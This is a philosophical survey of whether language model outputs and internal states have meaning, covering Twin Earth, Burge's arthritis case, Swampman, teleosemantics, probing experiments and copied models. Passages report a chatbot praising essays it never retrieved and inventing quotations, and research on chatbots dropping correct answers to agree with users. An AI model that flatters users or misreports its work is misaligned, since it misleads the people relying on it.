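They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. If Izzy learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he had joined our linguistic community. Although his case shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, so the case doesn't show that something without a mind could refer.

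If the argument is right, language models could have Twin Earth duplicates. Suppose developers on Earth and Twin Earth each trained a model on everything people had written by 1750. The two sets of text would match letter for letter, so the same program and starting weights would produce identical models. Yet "water" would refer to H2O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. The example also avoids a problem with human duplicates, who couldn't be physically identical because human bodies contain water.

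### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke's account of names included a condition that models may not meet. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor, although the name came from people who were. Kripke held that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply this kind of condition to language in general:

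1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about their meaning.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

They accept that people learn a great deal from these outputs. They think readers give the text a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and that this pretence often leads readers to true beliefs.

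To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a speaker, Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Even so, what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions help determine which one is in use. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but only footwear in Canadian English.

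Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated an objection of this kind. They allow that reference may require some intention to use words as the community does, but only an implicit one, of the sort that a small child has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that an implicit intention is enough. For them, Sita intends to talk about the mammal because a thought containing her concept of the mammal explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons for thinking that nothing comparable happens in a model:

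- Tokens are often fragments of words, chosen because they occur frequently and not because they mean anything.
- A model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) whether it means the mammal or the equipment.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the embedding that a token starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the transformer, the design behind current models, produces a new embedding for each word that reflects the words around it. The embeddings for "bank" can therefore differ between a text about rivers and one about money. If a model produces "a bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, perhaps nothing settles which kind of bat the sentence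 is about, but this is a much smaller problem than the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that encoding text as tokens loses information about what people use it for. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) counts against this. Kwon looked at messages in which people share something and want it either recognised or evaluated. A simple classifier could tell which they wanted from the internal states of six models, though three of the models tended to respond in the wrong way, for example by criticising the code of someone who was sharing a finished project. But this result concerns the *user's* intentions, and a model can carry information about what somebody else means without meaning anything itself.

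*Denotation Without Answerability*, a blog post by anotherpanacea, makes the more general reply that a correct account of tokens and vectors can't show on its own that a model has no intentions. A description of the brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument, which compares how Sita and a model would give directions to New York University. They say Sita remembers that a certain train goes there, whereas the model has no memories about the place, only statistics about tokens. Whether they are right about the model depends on what its internal states represent, which researchers can investigate.

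Other philosophers reject the first premise. Grindrod, following Emma Borg, suggests that people may have needed intentions to establish a linguistic convention, but that someone can follow it later without having the same intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that meaning is "a low bar". Human speakers sometimes say something other than what they have in mind, and their words still have their ordinary meaning. In their view, social conventions and the mechanisms that produce language give a chatbot's sentences meaning, so the chatbot needs neither intentions nor a mind.

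Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved and produced quotations that were not in them. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these quotations fabricated only if the output really meant that the lines were in the essays. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the output was false on the reading that Guinzburg naturally gave it. The appeal to convention is a better argument that a model's output has meaning. Every word in "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has a conventional meaning and nothing needs disambiguating, so it is hard to believe that the sentence means nothing when a model produces it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger case where the words leave several readings open.

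### Reference without any intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They argue that theories of reference mention intentions only because philosophers had human speakers in mind, and that we should revise the theories before applying them to machines. They propose that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. If most of the information a model associates with "Peano" ultimately comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of that information is false.

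Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad but a model has a single vector for the name, so if most of the training text about Muhammads was about a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score. Like the objection about "bat", this overlooks context. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that models can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee accepts that a model's words may inherit their reference from human use, but thinks a complete account must also explain how the model selects the right information about a name in a given context.

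Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make the more serious objection that most effects don't represent their causes. Cappelen and Dever can answer that reference requires stored information as well as a cause, but then they have to show that a model stores information about Peano and not just about the word "Peano".

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Steffen Koch defends a position closer to Kripke's, arguing that names in a model's output refer because the model inherits them from its training data. Mitchell Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this strategy is needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers a compromise, on which a model's names are not links in human chains of communication, but its outputs can still be true or false because of the intentions behind its design.

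### Whether accepting correction is deference

Burge's arthritis patient misunderstands the word "arthritis" but still has a belief about arthritis, partly because he is ready to accept correction from people who know how the word applies. Chatbots also change their answers when users correct them. Rhee counts accepting corrections among the public signs we use to judge that other speakers are referring to something. So perhaps a model defers to its community and needs no separate intention to do so.

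Research by Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Stone and Stojnić, found that chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and often repeated users' mistaken assumptions. Tuning on feedback seems to encourage this, because raters often prefer answers that support their mistakes. Burge's patient gives up his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh because he takes the doctor to know what "arthritis" applies to. A chatbot might correctly say that arthritis affects only the joints, then agree with a user who insists that it can occur in the thigh. If it would agree as readily with the patient as with the doctor, it is following whoever is speaking rather than the community's standard.

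This evidence concerns chatbots up to about early 2025, and later ones may do better. Researchers could test for something closer to deference by giving a model both right and wrong corrections about how a word is used. A speaker who defers should accept the right ones and question the wrong ones, especially those from someone with no expertise.

The effects of a correction also don't last beyond the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a model can adapt to corrections within a conversation, but that its weights don't change. They compare this with people who forget some of their beliefs. Forgetting doesn't seem to rule out deference, since if the patient forgot the doctor's remark overnight, he would still have deferred to the doctor the day before.

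Training seems to fall short of deference to experts, because it repeatedly adjusts a model towards what people are likely to write, including their common mistakes. If most writers used "arthritis" loosely, training on their text would make loose uses more probable, whereas a patient who defers wants to use the word as the experts do. Burge also thought of deference as a responsibility that speakers take on. It is hard to see how a model could take on such a responsibility if it can't have even an implicit intention to follow a convention.

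Mandelkern and Linzen's main argument can work without deference to experts. In 1750, no expert could have told Oscar the difference between water and XYZ, but his word "water" still referred to water because of the word's history. A language model may also depend less on deference than the arthritis patient does, because its training data probably included medical dictionaries.

*Technohybridism* (2026) points out that philosophers have paid more attention to how models get meaning from a community than to how the community's use of words changes once people read what models produce. If Burge is right, a patient's beliefs could come to depend partly on text that no person wrote if doctors began to use "arthritis" as chatbots do.

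### The meaning of outputs and the content of states

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of its internal states. They use the example of a person who speaks no French but reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. She has many beliefs, but whether the sentences mean anything when she utters them is a separate question. A photocopier is the opposite case, since it produces meaningful pages without representing what they are about.

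Grindrod thinks philosophers have often approached the meaning of a language model's outputs with the wrong kind of theory. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, for example, apply a version of teleosemantics, which explains what mental states are about by their functions. They require a model's states to carry information about the world and to have been selected for doing so. Training on text seems to select only for predicting words, so they look mainly to later tuning, where the model may acquire the function of matching the world if raters reward true answers. They also suggest that a model may pick up standards of correctness from examples in a prompt, or from records of games such as tic-tac-toe.

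Grindrod objects that a model gets most of its abilities from its original training, so it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of tuning made the difference between having content and having none. This objection is not very strong against teleosemantics, which holds that content depends on a system's history rather than its abilities. A small amount of selection for the right effect could be enough.

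Grindrod proposes using theories of *linguistic* meaning, which explain how someone can use words that already have a meaning. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Aristotle's friends were producers, because they could meet him and add information about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, but can still use the name to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that models are only ever consumers, so their words have meaning, but that meaning depends on people who deal with the world more directly. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept.

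Millikan's theory of language fits models more easily. She treats words as lineages that people keep reproducing because this helps speakers and hearers cooperate. Each use of a word gets its meaning from its lineage, whatever its producer has in mind. An ant's trail that happens to spell a word doesn't belong to the word's lineage, because past uses of the word don't explain the trail's shape. A model, however, produces a word because of how people have used it before. Grindrod adds that the word's function should help explain why the model produces it, and thinks this is true of a large model but not of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the one before.

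If Grindrod is right, a model's sentences can be about Peano without the model having any thoughts about him. Goldstein and Levinstein look for content in the activations instead. Their main example is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

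A probe might succeed by reconstructing the board from information that the model never uses. To check this, the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model also did equally well on a quarter of the possible games that they had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised sequences of moves. In another study, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that activations in the Llama-2 models tracked the locations of places and the dates of events.

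This is strong evidence that the activations have a structure that matches the board and that the model uses it. It leaves open what makes them about an *Othello* board. Suppose people elsewhere play a different game, whose pieces and rules happen to produce exactly the same lists of moves. A model trained on their lists could be identical to Li's. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can't determine what a state refers to, since different things can share a structure, but they add that the state's causes and the history of its selection may determine it. They argue that training selects weights for reducing errors, and that representing the world may be a means of predicting text about it. On this view, the states of the two identical models could have different contents because the models come from different communities.

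A model's activations could have content without the model believing anything. Beliefs and desires also have to guide action in a fairly stable way, but a model's answers can change a lot with small changes in the wording of a question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that a model might have a stable goal such as pleasing the user. They conclude that models represent the world, but that the evidence doesn't settle whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

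### A name that nobody has used before

If the wind blows a page of a biography into a broken photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it derives from what the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning and examine whether all of a model's output could have meaning in this way. If it could, we could explain why a model's words mean something without crediting the model with beliefs or intentions.

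Models produce many sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think these can have derivative meaning too. A simple program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", would be false but meaningful, because its words come from human text and the program reliably preserves their structure. For large models, they propose that the important feature is intelligibility. These models produce intelligible text because they were trained on it, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

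Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns. If the community had spoken a language with the same sentences but very different meanings, training would have produced exactly the same model. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model's words lack meaning. Oscar would also have been exactly the same if the lakes had contained XYZ, and externalists don't conclude that his word "water" means nothing. Speakers of the other language would also understand the text, so the example changes what the text means but not whether it can be understood. A better test would be text with the same patterns that no one had ever understood.

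New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it can't have inherited this reference from the training data. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and makes up names for its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this task but did not test it systematically.

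They consider whether the new name could get its reference from someone's attitudes at another stage:

| Possible source of the reference | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during tuning | Models without this tuning could probably do the task too |
| The developers' intentions | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text |
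| The user's intentions in writing the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer |
| The reader's interpretation, as Cappelen and Dever propose | Readers can also interpret marks that the wind has left in sand, and those marks mean nothing |

The objection about random prompts is weaker than it looks. By Lederman and Mahowald's own account, a string of words produced by a random process is not a meaningful sentence. If a randomly generated request for a new name means nothing, it is much less clear that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. In the real case, the user asked for a new name for a real person, and this may be enough to make the name refer to that person. But this explanation works less well when a model makes up a name during a long task without being asked, perhaps for a program fault that no person has noticed.

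Lederman and Mahowald find it simpler to suppose that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This supposition would also help predict the model's answers to further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. So anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should take the new names as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is doubtful.

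Lederman and Mahowald name Davidson as an interpretationist, but he would probably have resisted this conclusion. He thought that even a successful interpreter would be wrong to attribute beliefs to Swampman, who lacked the right history. A model trained only on text has a history with human writing, but it has never responded to a house or the moon alongside another speaker. Anyone who thinks successful interpretation is enough for Swampman to have beliefs has less reason to deny that the model's words are about anything.

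### Meaning as relations among words

Some internalists would say that meaning lies in how words or concepts relate to one another, so this search for chains, histories and intentions is unnecessary. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended language models this way in 2022, arguing that a model that captures these relations can use words meaningfully without any contact with the things they refer to.

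Models do capture many such relations. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, which learned only from text, had also captured how colours relate. They gave it the names of a few reddish colours with the numbers that computers use to display them, and it could then work out which numbers went with names for blues. It seems to have already had something like a map of the colours, and needed only a few examples to match it to the numbers.

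Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations can fit many different things. The word "and" is the internalist's best case, because its meaning seems to consist in the rule that "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and false otherwise. But an electrical circuit whose light comes on only when two switches are on has the same pattern, and nobody thinks the circuit is about truth. So a model's use of "and" expresses the ordinary concept only if the sentences on either side already mean something.

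An internalist can reply that a model relates "and" to thousands of other words, and that no simple circuit matches this whole pattern. That complexity makes rival interpretations harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. The models trained on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750 would relate words in exactly the same ways, yet if Putnam is right, their sentences about water would be true of different liquids. Relations among words may well explain how a model reasons about water, as narrow content was supposed to explain why Oscar and his twin both walk to the kitchen. But those relations don't explain why the model's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ.

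## What a copy of an AI system inherits

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them in minutes, whereas nobody can copy a human brain exactly. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's states are about anything, but if they are, we can ask whether the states of its copy are about the same thing.

### What has to match

A running model contains activations as well as weights. The activations, where Goldstein and Levinstein look for content, depend on both the weights and the text the model is processing. If one person asks a chatbot about gout and another asks it about Othello, the same weights produce very different activations.

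Duplicating a model mid-conversation would therefore require copying the conversation as well as the weights. The same program would then produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The two models might still produce different next words, because most chatbots pick each word partly at random.

Some systems also keep memories outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records the agent's observations in a file, in ordinary English. The program then selects the most relevant memories and has a language model turn them into a plan for the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited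 every resident and asked what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. If they are right, copying the weights would not copy the agent's beliefs, since all the agents in Smallville use the same language model. An agent with the same weights but an empty file would not plan the party, whereas one with a different language model and the original file might keep inviting guests. The file resembles Otto's notebook but is more plausibly internal, because the agent's program consults it in making every plan.

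Even a copy of both the weights and the file would not share every belief with the original. The thought "I have invited everyone" would be true when the original agent has it but false when the copy does, because "I" refers to whoever is thinking.

### Five kinds of duplicate

Two AI systems can come to have the same or similar weights in at least five ways:

1. A company runs the same weights on a second computer for the same work.
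2. Someone puts the same weights to a different use, or moves them to a community that uses words differently.
3. Someone copies the weights and trains the copy further.
4. Two teams train models separately, and the models turn out alike.
5. Weights identical to those of a trained model arise by chance.

Running a model's weights elsewhere produces a causal copy, even if the copy is used differently. Training that copy further changes its weights, so it is no longer an internal duplicate, and even an internalist can accept that its states differ in content from the original's.

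Suppose two teams separately run the same training program on the same text, from the same starting weights. Apart from rounding, they will get identical models. Neither model is a causal copy of the other or a chance duplicate, because the same text shaped both. In practice, teams use different text and different starting weights, so their models are alike only in some respects.

Only weights that arise by chance are comparable to Swampman. Training usually starts from random weights, which could in principle match those of a finished model. If a model has 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and every combination is equally likely, the odds of drawing a particular combination are one in 2 to the power of 128 billion, a number with more than 38 billion digits.

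Even this model would have more of a past than Swampman. Someone would have to load its weights into a working program, which includes a human-made list matching tokens to letters. If the model produced the word "arthritis" in answer to a question about stiff fingers, English usage would explain the spelling, but no earlier use of the word would explain why the model produced it there.

*Understanding AI* (2024) classes Swampman as a "semantic zombie", something that behaves as if its states had content when they have none. It treats the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely reproduce patterns in text, as the same idea applied to models. The comparison is misleading in one respect. Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts on the grounds that he has no past, but a language model has a long history of training on human writing. People who call it a parrot think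 this is the wrong kind of history. Whether they are right doesn't depend on what we conclude about Swampman.

### A classifier with two inputs

A very small network shows what is at stake when someone puts the same weights to a new use. It takes two voltages, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 5, and calculates

*s* = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂

If *s* is greater than 3, the output is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

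An engineer connects the classifier to two thermometers in a greenhouse, where an output of 1 opens a vent. Each thermometer gives one volt for every 10 °C. She then connects an exact copy to two pressure gauges on a boiler, where an output of 1 opens a relief valve. Each gauge gives one volt for every 2 bar.

| Inputs | Calculation | Output | In the greenhouse | On the boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
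| 4 and 2 volts | 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 | 1 | 40 °C and 20 °C, a weighted average of 32 °C (limit 30 °C) | 8 bar and 4 bar, a weighted average of 6.4 bar (limit 6 bar) |
| 2 and 4 volts | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 | 0 | 20 °C and 40 °C, a weighted average of 28 °C | 4 bar and 8 bar, a weighted average of 5.6 bar |

The arithmetic is identical in both places. But if an output of 1 represents anything, it seems to represent the greenhouse as too hot in one place and the boiler pressure as too high in the other. Heating the boiler room to 50 °C would not affect whether the boiler classifier's output was correct, as long as the pressure stayed the same.

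An internalist could say that both outputs mean only that *s* is greater than 3. This content is the same everywhere, but too few outputs would then count as mistakes. If both thermometers jam at 4 volts on a cold day, the vent opens when it shouldn't, and we would ordinarily say that the classifier has wrongly indicated heat. The internalist would have to say that it has made no mistake, because *s* is greater than 3.

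The externalist also has to explain why the system's internal state represents heat rather than another cause of its output. Sunshine warms the greenhouse, the heat changes the voltages, and the voltages change the output. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that correlation alone can't determine which of several causes an internal state represents. Davidson faced the same problem with the causes of a television viewer's words. The greenhouse's vent may help identify the right cause. Opening it is useful when the air is hot, whatever the voltage, so heat is the natural candidate.

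Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat it as an open question what determines the content of a vector inside a neural network. They mention its relations to inputs from the environment, to the system's behaviour, to training examples and to other vehicles. These candidates give different results for the copied classifier:

- If inputs determine content, it changes when the engineer connects the gauges.
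- If behaviour determines content, it changes when the output starts to operate the valve.
- If training examples determine content, and the engineer trained the classifier on greenhouse records, the copy's output still means that it is too hot.
- If only relations to other vehicles matter, the two classifiers have the same content throughout.

Our judgements seem to depend on why someone moved the classifier. If an assistant plugs the pressure gauges into the greenhouse controller by mistake, we naturally say that the controller is wrongly indicating heat. If the engineer connects them on purpose, we naturally say that the output now indicates pressure, even though the wires and the numbers could be the same in both cases.

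This suggests that the classifier's content comes from the engineer's intentions, as the content of Dretske's fuel gauge would come from a designer. The example therefore doesn't show that a machine can have content of its own, but it does show that copying every number doesn't settle what the copy's output means.

The framework in Giunti and Garavaglia's *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) makes the same separation for much larger networks. It assigns a property to each position in a vector and interprets each weight only in relation to the properties it acts on. Under this framework, the classifier's weight of 0.6 would act on a temperature in the greenhouse and on a pressure at the boiler. Giunti and Garavaglia say that the framework does not explain what makes one assignment of properties the right one.

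### Functions that come from training

A machine may not need an engineer's intentions to give it functions if it can get them from training. Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation, which allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. If evolution were the only source, a language model's states would have no functions. Shea also allows functions to come from patterns of behaviour that become stable because they succeed, as long as internal states play a reliable part in that success.

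Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first. But his states could acquire content as he dealt with his surroundings and learned from feedback. Davidson also thought that Swampman needed only time, but Shea better explains why time would help. Some of Swampman's responses would persist *because* they had worked.

Landau and Keren think the Swampman case is especially relevant to AI because language models did not evolve. But Swampman has not learned anything either, while a language model has been trained extensively. The model is more like the rewired ferret, whose auditory cortex did not evolve for vision but adapted to input from the eyes. If Shea is right, a trained model could have states with content from its first day of use.

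Training may not be the right kind of history. Goldstein and Levinstein call it a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing errors. But evolution works on a population, whose more successful members leave more offspring. The usual training method adjusts a single set of weights, which has no competitors or offspring, by moving each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

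According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection should also include processes that keep some things and discard others without reproduction, as may happen with connections in the brain. Training doesn't quite fit this description either, because it changes the weights instead of choosing among them. Still, a trained weight has its value because of the effects that similar values had earlier in training. That seems close enough to selection for a teleosemanticist's purposes, since it explains the weight by its effects.

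Copying a model may also pass on functions more clearly than copying a person would. A machine that scanned Davidson would have copied a tumour as faithfully as a heart. Copying a file is just as indiscriminate, but developers decide which models to copy, and they mostly copy the ones that work well. So the second copy of a successful model exists partly because of what the first one did.

A random duplicate of the small classifier may soon stop being a mere product of chance. Suppose a program chooses at random from ten possible values for each weight and ten for the threshold. It has one chance in a thousand of producing 0.6, 0.4 and 3. On Shea's view, a classifier that arose this way would have no settled content at first. But if the engineer generates thousands of random classifiers, tries them in the greenhouse and keeps one that opens the vent at the right times, she has selected it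 for what it does. The greenhouse then has a classifier with those numbers because they work, even though they first arose by chance.

Further training raises the question of how long an old function lasts. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flight is not the function of a penguin's flippers. To deal with such cases, Paul Griffiths in 1993 and Peter Godfrey-Smith in 1994 proposed that a trait's function depends on recent selection. Similarly, if a hospital further trains a copy of a general chatbot to sort its records, the copy's functions could depend on that recent training.

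In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues observe that training a network on a new task can give its existing representations new roles. They compare this with a brain region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects but now also helps people read. In the hospital's model, states that once helped predict medical conversations might acquire the function of sorting patients.

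Other states might lose their functions. If the hospital's records never mention Othello, nothing in the new training would correct a change that damaged the model's ability to follow the game. The states behind this ability would then be like an emu's wings, which selection no longer maintains for flight. A strict version of the recent-selection view implies that these states could eventually stop representing an Othello board while still tracking it perfectly, which is hard to believe. Schwartz suggested a milder version in 1999 that avoids this result. It says that where there is no variation for selection to work on, a trait keeps its function as long as it is still useful.

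### What each position implies

The table below assumes that the original model's states have content and that any stored memory is copied along with the weights. A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from a position rather than stated by its defenders. The unmarked verdicts on weights that arise by chance carry over what Davidson, Millikan, Shea and Fodor said about Swampman or a similar double. The internalist's verdicts follow from the definition of internalism, setting aside words like "I".

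| Position | Second run, same use | New use or community | Copy trained further | Alike through separate training | Chance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Same content, because the community is the same† | Same at first; may change as the model becomes part of the new community† | May differ if the new text reflects a different usage† | Same if both learned from one community; otherwise may differ† | Unclear, because Burge's duplicates both have a past† |
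| Davidson | Same if a copy inherits the original's history; none yet if it needs its own† | Same until the copy has a history in the new place† | May gain content through new interactions† | Same if the same things typically caused both models' words† | None |
| Millikan | Same, because copying passes on functions† | Same at first; may differ once people copy the model for its new job† | May gain new functions† | Same where training produced the same functions† | None |
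| Shea | Same, because both depend on the same training† | Same until redesign, or until success in the new job stabilises a new use† | May differ where training stabilises new uses† | Same where the states do the same jobs† | None settled at first |
| Fodor | Same, because the same things would cause the states† | Changes as soon as different things are nearby† | Depends on the new dispositions and what is nearby† | Same for exact duplicates in similar surroundings† | Has content at once |
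| Internalism | Same | Same | May differ, because the weights differ | Same if the models match exactly | Same |

Davidson's verdict on a second run of a model is the hardest to infer. He objected that nothing connected Swampman's readiness to say "house" with houses. A copied model's readiness to produce the word is connected with houses through the original's training, which favours letting the copy inherit whatever the original had. But Davidson also thought that a creature needs causal interactions of its own before it can think, and a copy has had none.

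If Davidson insisted on this requirement, he would have to say which things count as separate thinkers. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation with a model might involve a different agent. If so, every chat would begin with a new agent that had no thoughts, even if the same weights had already produced many conversations. Anyone who believes the original model has thoughts will probably find it easier to accept that each copy inherits them.

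The verdicts on moving a model to a new community also depend on whether the model has stored memory. Slow switching depends on what a person picks up in the new place, but a model with fixed weights and no such memory keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. After ten years on Twin Earth, its dispositions would still have come entirely from text written on Earth, so on a theory that traces dispositions to their sources, its word "water" might never come to mean twater. The same model with a memory file could switch, because the file would gradually fill with sentences from its conversations there.

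Fodor's rule gives the opposite result. As soon as someone turned the model on near a lake of XYZ, its word "water" would mean XYZ, even if the model had been on Earth the day before. The rule gave the same awkward result for Davidson on the morning after an unnoticed swap.

### An arthritis case for a model

To recreate Burge's case for a language model, we have to keep the training text the same but change how people outside the text use the word "arthritis".

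Suppose teams in two communities train models with the same program, from the same starting weights. Each team uses a collection of letters from patients, and the two collections happen to be identical. The patients complain of stiff fingers and painful knees, say that their arthritis is worse in the mornings and mention parents who had it too. None mentions a thigh or explains what arthritis is. In one community, doctors apply "arthritis" only to inflammation of the joints. In the other, they apply it to the wider class of ailments that Burge called tharthritis.

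The teams end up with identical models. A user in each community then describes a pain in the thigh, and each model replies, "You may have arthritis in your thigh." The first model's reply is mistaken because nobody can have arthritis there, but the second model's reply may well be right. If "arthritis" in each reply means what that model's community means by it, two internally identical models have produced sentences with different contents.

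This case would fail if each collection included its own community's dictionary. An accurate dictionary would define arthritis as affecting only the joints in the first community but not in the second, so the collections would differ, and so would the models. Because the models would no longer be internal duplicates, an internalist could easily explain the difference in content.

The teams could put the *same* dictionary in both collections, but if it limits arthritis to the joints, a model trained on it might no longer suggest arthritis in the thigh, and it could pick out inflammation of the joints without depending on local doctors. It would then resemble McKinsey's man who fully understands the word and goes to bed before the rheumatologists vote to change it. The case works only if the model's training text leaves open what the word applies to, as the patient's casual conversations did.

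Ordinary large models have probably been trained on hundreds of definitions of arthritis and on medical textbooks. Even without the definitions, the doctors' wider usage would probably show up in patients' letters, since some patients would have been diagnosed with arthritis in the thigh. The case is more realistic for a rare word, such as a new technical term, that appears a few times in the training text without explanation. If the model can look words up during a conversation, the comparison has to stop before it does, just as Burge's stops before the doctor answers.

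The more basic objection is that the model's word may have no connection to the doctors' usage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that externalism alone does not provide this connection, since an externalist can still require an intention to refer. Burge's patient presumably intends to talk about the condition doctors call arthritis. If the models intend nothing, their sentences may differ only in how each community's readers interpret them.

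*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) discusses how people might adopt a word from an AI system whose language is alien to them. It distinguishes two kinds of deference, which helps to clarify what kind of connection Burge needs. Semantic deference is part of what the word means, so "arthritis" would mean something like "whatever doctors call 'arthritis'". Metasemantic deference helps to determine what the word means but is not part of the meaning.

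If the models' words involved only semantic deference, both models could express the same content and apply it to different ailments. McKinsey explains the original case in much the same way, and this would not refute internalism. Burge's argument needs metasemantic deference, which would give the first model's word the meaning *arthritis* and the second's the meaning *tharthritis*. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* warns that the human notion of deference may not apply to AI systems. Burge's conclusion is therefore less secure for models than for patients, even if the two cases are otherwise alike.

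### Comparing and moving internal states

Researchers can examine a model's internal states much more easily than a person's, so experiments may seem able to settle whether two models represent the same things. Baker and colleagues distinguish two methods of comparison.

One method measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. For example, a researcher shows both systems pictures of a cat, a dog and a car and records the activations. If the cat's activations are close to the dog's and far from the car's in both systems, the systems are alike in this respect, even if none of their individual activations match. Baker and colleagues explain that this tests whether the systems contain similar information in a similar format. It doesn't test whether either system uses that information.

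In the other method, called stitching, a researcher feeds activations from one model into the later layers of another and checks whether the second model still performs well. If it does, the second model can use the first model's internal states.

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) reported that the geometries of language models trained only on text and vision models trained on images converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that this similarity grows as models improve. They proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that models are becoming alike because they are all learning the structure of the same reality.

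Landau and Keren object that similar structure doesn't determine what a structure represents. They also describe a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues challenge the similarity measurements. Larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations, and when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained. The correction weakens the evidence that separately trained models are becoming alike, but Landau and Keren's objection about content would stand even if every similarity had survived.

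Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, went further and moved activations between four small models that different companies had trained (Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral and FLAN-T5). Their activations are not directly interchangeable, so he trained a separate network to translate one model's activations into another's.

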